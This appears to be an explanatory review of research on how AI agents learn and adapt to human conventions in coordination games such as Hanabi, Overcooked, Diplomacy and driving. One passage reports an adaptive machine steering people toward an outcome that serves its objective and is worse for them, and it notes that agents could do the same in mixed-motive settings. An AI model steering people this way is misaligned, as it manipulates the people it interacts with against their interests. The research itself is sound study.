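Diplomacy players often have a lot of experience, but they can't easily tell which decision caused a loss because seven-player games are long and varied. Best responses to clones of human players scored far above an average player's share in games with those clones, and the one entered in the tournament still scored above that share with people. Human play therefore seems to leave room for sizeable gains, and the mixture of player types in Diplodocus's search allows for this.

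## Is there one stable convention, and can the data reveal it?

Even if everyone in a dataset plays an equilibrium, they may not all play the same one. They may also have changed their convention since the data was collected, or the data may not include the situations that would identify it.

### People with different conventions

Suppose two players each choose L or R and score 1 point if they match. In the population, 60% of people always choose L and 40% always choose R. An agent that always chooses L matches 60% of its partners. An agent that copies the average, choosing L 60% of the time, matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. But an agent that identifies its partner's convention can approach 100%. If it starts with L and then repeats its partner's last choice, it matches 96% of the time over ten rounds.

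A single policy fitted to everyone's moves cannot do this. A clone reproduces the 60/40 split and matches its partner's choice 52% of the time. With a moderate penalty, self-play anchored to that clone moves the agent toward always choosing L. This raises the average match rate to 60% but leaves the agent unable to coordinate with the other 40% of people. Hu and colleagues similarly say that OSP may fail to model partners of different skill levels if the data combine many players.

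As in the Stag Hunt, pooled data don't show whether there are separate groups. L could make up 60% of moves because 60% of people always choose it, or because everyone chooses it at random 60% of the time. In the second case, no agent could match its partner more than 60% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know which moves came from the same person. Two moves by one person always agree if people have fixed conventions, but agree only 52% of the time if everyone randomises. Player identifiers can therefore be more useful than extra anonymous moves. Fukushima and Puphal note that the games released for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* have no player identifiers.

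Training with varied partners may not solve the problem either, because an agent can raise its average score over a population while remaining unable to work with some of its members. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their method estimates how well each strategy cooperates with the others and uses these estimates to choose training partners for the next strategy. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the resulting agent on several subjective measures, but the objective comparisons used other agents and a human proxy.

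In a single round of the L/R game, changing the mix of training partners can't help, because any gain with one group is a loss with the other. The agent has to learn something about its partner before it chooses.

### Identifying the partner during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents an agent that sorts partners into types. Its designers trained an encoder on recorded games between agents, clustered similar strategies, and trained the agent to respond to each cluster. During play, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the types that yield accurate predictions.

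The agent also has to notice if its partner switches strategy. Suppose people follow their convention 90% of the time, and a partner plays L ten times before switching to R. An agent that started with a 60% belief in L and assumes that types never change needs 11 R moves before it considers R more likely. The method instead uses an algorithm called fixed share, which redistributes a small part of the weight among all types after each move. If 5% is split equally between the two types, two R moves are enough. A single R raises the agent's belief in R to only about 21%, so it won't abandon the convention over one mistake.

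The types came from games between agents, although the method can also use human games. If someone uses a convention that fits none of these types, the agent can only respond as if they belonged to one of them. In the reported experiments, the agent did better than existing methods with both people and other agents in a more demanding version of Overcooked.

*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that uses its earlier games with a partner to choose its actions, and improves as it sees more of those games. In an Overcooked study with 36 people, it received the highest ratings for collaboration and adaptivity, and 18 participants chose it as their favourite partner. Many said its coordination improved as they played, which is direct evidence that people noticed the adaptation. However, better coordination could come from learning a partner's pace or mistakes, not only their convention.

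Adapting is easier if the agent doesn't have to relearn the task for every partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split the agent's network into a task module g, which all partners share, and a separate module pᵢ for each partner i. The agent's policy multiplies their action probabilities:

πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) pᵢ(a | z) / Z,

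where z is the task module's internal description of the situation and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. During training, a penalty keeps g close to the average of the agent's best responses to its partners.

The average was a bad policy in the L/R game, but here it is a useful starting point. Suppose we add a third option that never scores. The task module learns to choose L 60% of the time, R 40% of the time and the third option never. With a new partner, the agent already avoids the third option and only needs to learn whether that partner uses L or R.

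Shih and colleagues tested this design in a choice game, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi. Agents trained with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners. Those partners were not live people but hand-designed policies, self-play agents or, in one test, policies built from recorded human choices.

### Conventions that partners create

Some conventions don't exist until two partners meet. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes cultural conventions, such as driving on the right in the United States, from personal ones, such as a special handshake between friends. An agent can learn a cultural convention from recordings of other people, but it has to develop a personal one with its partner.

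Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play a game in which partners scored if they chose the same good option. Partners could communicate only by seeing each other's choices after each try. They coordinated easily when there was one good option, but initially did worse when there were two. After five tries, they moved to a new task. If it offered the same two good options as before, they usually kept to their earlier choice and coordinated well on the first try. They did much worse if the two good options were new.

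*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a language model develop shared descriptions. Partners took turns describing an ambiguous figure made of geometric shapes for the other to pick from a grid of ten. Each pair played 50 rounds and saw every figure five times. The model was GPT-5, run in October 2025 with little reasoning.

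Human pairs improved from 81% accuracy to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. They often settled on an analogy, such as "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99% but still used about 56 words, mostly describing shapes or combining shapes with analogies. Pairs of one human and one GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%. The humans in these pairs often proposed short names that the model did not adopt.

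In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Mixed pairs then used about as many words as human pairs and became somewhat more accurate, but human pairs remained clearly more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Copying the style of human conventions was therefore not enough to match human pairs, because the model and its partner also had to see the same resemblance in a figure.

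### People play differently with agents

Participants wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to people, even though they weren't told whether their partner was human. Data from human pairs would therefore have been a poor guide to how similar people would talk to the model.

People's strategies can also depend on whether their partner is a human or an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares the two in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages before every round. With a human partner, 40% of people used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, making it the most common strategy. Nobody used it with the AI. Instead, 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Overall cooperation was only about 8 percentage points higher with the AI, so most of the change in strategy isn't visible in the average. A model trained to imitate play between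 people would wrongly predict that these unconditional cooperators would retaliate. However, this is a mixed-motive game, and the difference may be smaller when partners share every reward.

Fukushima and colleagues measured how often people in Hanabi failed when they played a card that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, the failure rate expected from the literal information was 68.5%, but the actual rate was 22.3%. In games with rule-based agents, the expected rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. People made these plays around 5% of the time in both settings. The two settings had different groups of players, so skill explains some of the difference.

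Comparing how the same people play with different agents avoids that problem. Fukushima and colleagues found 22 people who had played at least three games with each of two agents, one that chose hints by reasoning about intent and one that did not. All 22 beat the literal prediction by more with the first agent, by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse or touch a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action and on the hidden action of a machine with a different goal. The researchers ran three experiments with 20 participants each and changed only how the machine learned.

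When the machine adjusted slowly, play settled near a Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted quickly, people could in effect choose first and let it respond. Play then moved to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses by anticipating the follower's best response, and people did better. In another experiment, the machine made small changes to its policy, measured how people's responses affected its objective, and kept changing in the direction that improved it. Play moved toward the outcome that was best for the machine's objective and worse for the people, even though they were responding well to the choices they faced.

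Data collected with one of these machines would have poorly predicted play with another. An adaptive agent therefore also helps determine the convention it is trying to learn. If both players receive the same reward, they prefer the same outcome, at least as far as the reward captures what the person wants. In driving or Diplomacy, where players' rewards can differ, the agent could steer people toward an equilibrium that is worse for them.

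A fixed clone can't represent any of this adaptation, and Hu and colleagues note that its response to a convention that appears during the agent's training is not well defined. Replayed traffic is a more extreme case, because the recorded cars don't react at all.

### Outdated and inferior conventions

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Suppose an agent's anchor comes from earlier recordings and keeps left 99% of the time. If everyone else now keeps right, the agent's penalised best response in the driving game satisfies

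log(π(right)/π(left)) = log(0.01/0.99) + 1/λ.

The agent keeps right 99.6% of the time with λ = 0.1, but only 60% of the time with λ = 0.2 and 22% with λ = 0.3. An anchor strong enough to determine which convention the agent learns can also prevent it from following people when they change that convention. If the agent trains only with copies that share the old anchor, it may never encounter the new convention.

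Newer data can correct the anchor, but they may include games played by people who have adapted to earlier agents. Training on those games could preserve a convention that the agents introduced. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording which players were agents and continuing to collect games between people.

People may also be following a convention that they would gladly leave. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds and pays each player 1 point per round for matching on L and 2 for matching on R. If a partner starts with L, an agent that always follows scores 20. Suppose the agent instead plays R for the first three rounds while the partner stays on L. If the partner then switches to R, each player finishes with 34. Otherwise, the agent can return to L and finish with 17. Trying R raises the agent's expected score if the chance of a switch is above 3/17, or about 18%.

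In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to test for such partners. They group self-play policies into conventions by how well the policies work together, then train partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both these adaptable partners and partners that never change. The table shows normalised scores for the better of the method's two variants, on versions of three tasks where every convention has a different value.

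| Task | Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Dividing up manufacturing steps | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The co-play agent had learned to follow, so it settled for the first convention it shared with a partner. In the manufacturing task, two followers could also get stuck waiting for each other. In the action-matching task, when a partner was committed to the worst convention, ConventionPlay usually tried alternatives for three to six steps, while most other agents adopted that convention within three.

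Sriraman and colleagues report that this probing lowered scores by 0–5% with fixed partners. The loss was larger in one version of the manufacturing task, where their agent scored 74 and the best alternative scored 81. All the partners were simulated, and an agent that deliberately breaks a working convention may confuse or annoy people more.

### What a record can leave open

In the signalling game, more examples of the red and green symbols would not have narrowed down the 18 remaining codes. Extra data help only if they include a situation where the remaining conventions differ. If such a situation accounts for one recorded move in 1,000, you need about 3,000 independent moves for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

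The value of rare conventions can also be hard to measure. Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 off-belief agents from using eight types of play that relied heavily on Hanabi conventions. The score losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The agents could apparently replace one lost convention with another until too many were missing. A human proxy that lacks a few conventions might therefore look adequate in tests that remove or examine them one at a time.

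How much we can infer from a record of people's choices also depends on what we assume about the situations it doesn't cover. Suppose there are ten situations, each with two equally good options. If people choose the same option in all ten, one observation is enough. If their choices are unrelated, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conventions and we need to observe every situation. Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict their choice in another. OSP can generalise much further because it assumes equilibrium. If the record covers only three of the ten situations, we can't tell from it which assumption holds for the other seven.

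The players in the data may also be unusual. In the games with rule-based agents that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, and the median participant played only two games. Selecting successful games also changes how often some kinds of play appear. Plays made just after a colour hint about a different card were 1.08% of all plays in the challenge's higher-scoring games, less than half their share in the less selective sample from hanab.live.

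Those two samples otherwise agreed closely on how much players relied on conventions in each type of situation (correlation 0.97). But both came from the same community, so the agreement is not evidence about Hanabi players elsewhere.

Even complete records of one person's play may be ambiguous. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a method that tries to infer which tasks a partner can do by comparing their behaviour with simulated games. It becomes unreliable when people with the same abilities behave differently, because a single simulated game can't represent them all. To study this with people, the researchers collected 225 Overcooked games from 15 participants. The same difficulty applies to conventions. If a cook never fetches plates, they may be following a division of labour, or they may not have noticed that the soup is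 ready.

### More data, chosen questions and new partners

More data from the same source reduce random error and eventually cover the rare situations those people get into. Data that identify players can also distinguish a population whose members follow different conventions from one whose members each vary their choices. But if 90% of a website's users choose L, collecting more of their games will only make us more certain of the 90%, even if the figure is 60% everywhere else. Records of human pairs also can't show how people respond to moves that only an agent would make.

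Researchers can resolve some ambiguities much faster by choosing what to ask. In the signalling game, asking a speaker for the blue symbol would reduce the 18 codes to one. Even with no examples, 13 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any of the 6,840 codes. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* let participants see the assistant's intended action and correct it, which can reveal what a person expects before a mistake happens.

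People may not do what they say they would, especially in a fast game, so it is safer to put them in the situation and watch than to ask. Researchers also can't write questions to distinguish between conventions they haven't thought of.

Testing the agent with people whose data wasn't used in training can reveal some of what records and questions miss, including how people adapt to the agent. These partners should come from the groups the agent will join, and some should play repeatedly, since one short game reveals little about whether a convention will form or last. A failed test won't necessarily show whether the agent had the wrong convention or lacked skill. Comparing its results across several human partners can help, particularly if researchers report each partner's score. An average match rate of 60% could mean moderate success with everyone, or perfect coordination with 60% of people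 and none with the rest.

Small trials can easily miss a minority convention. If 5% of people use it, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen partners will. It takes 59 partners to bring that chance below 5%.
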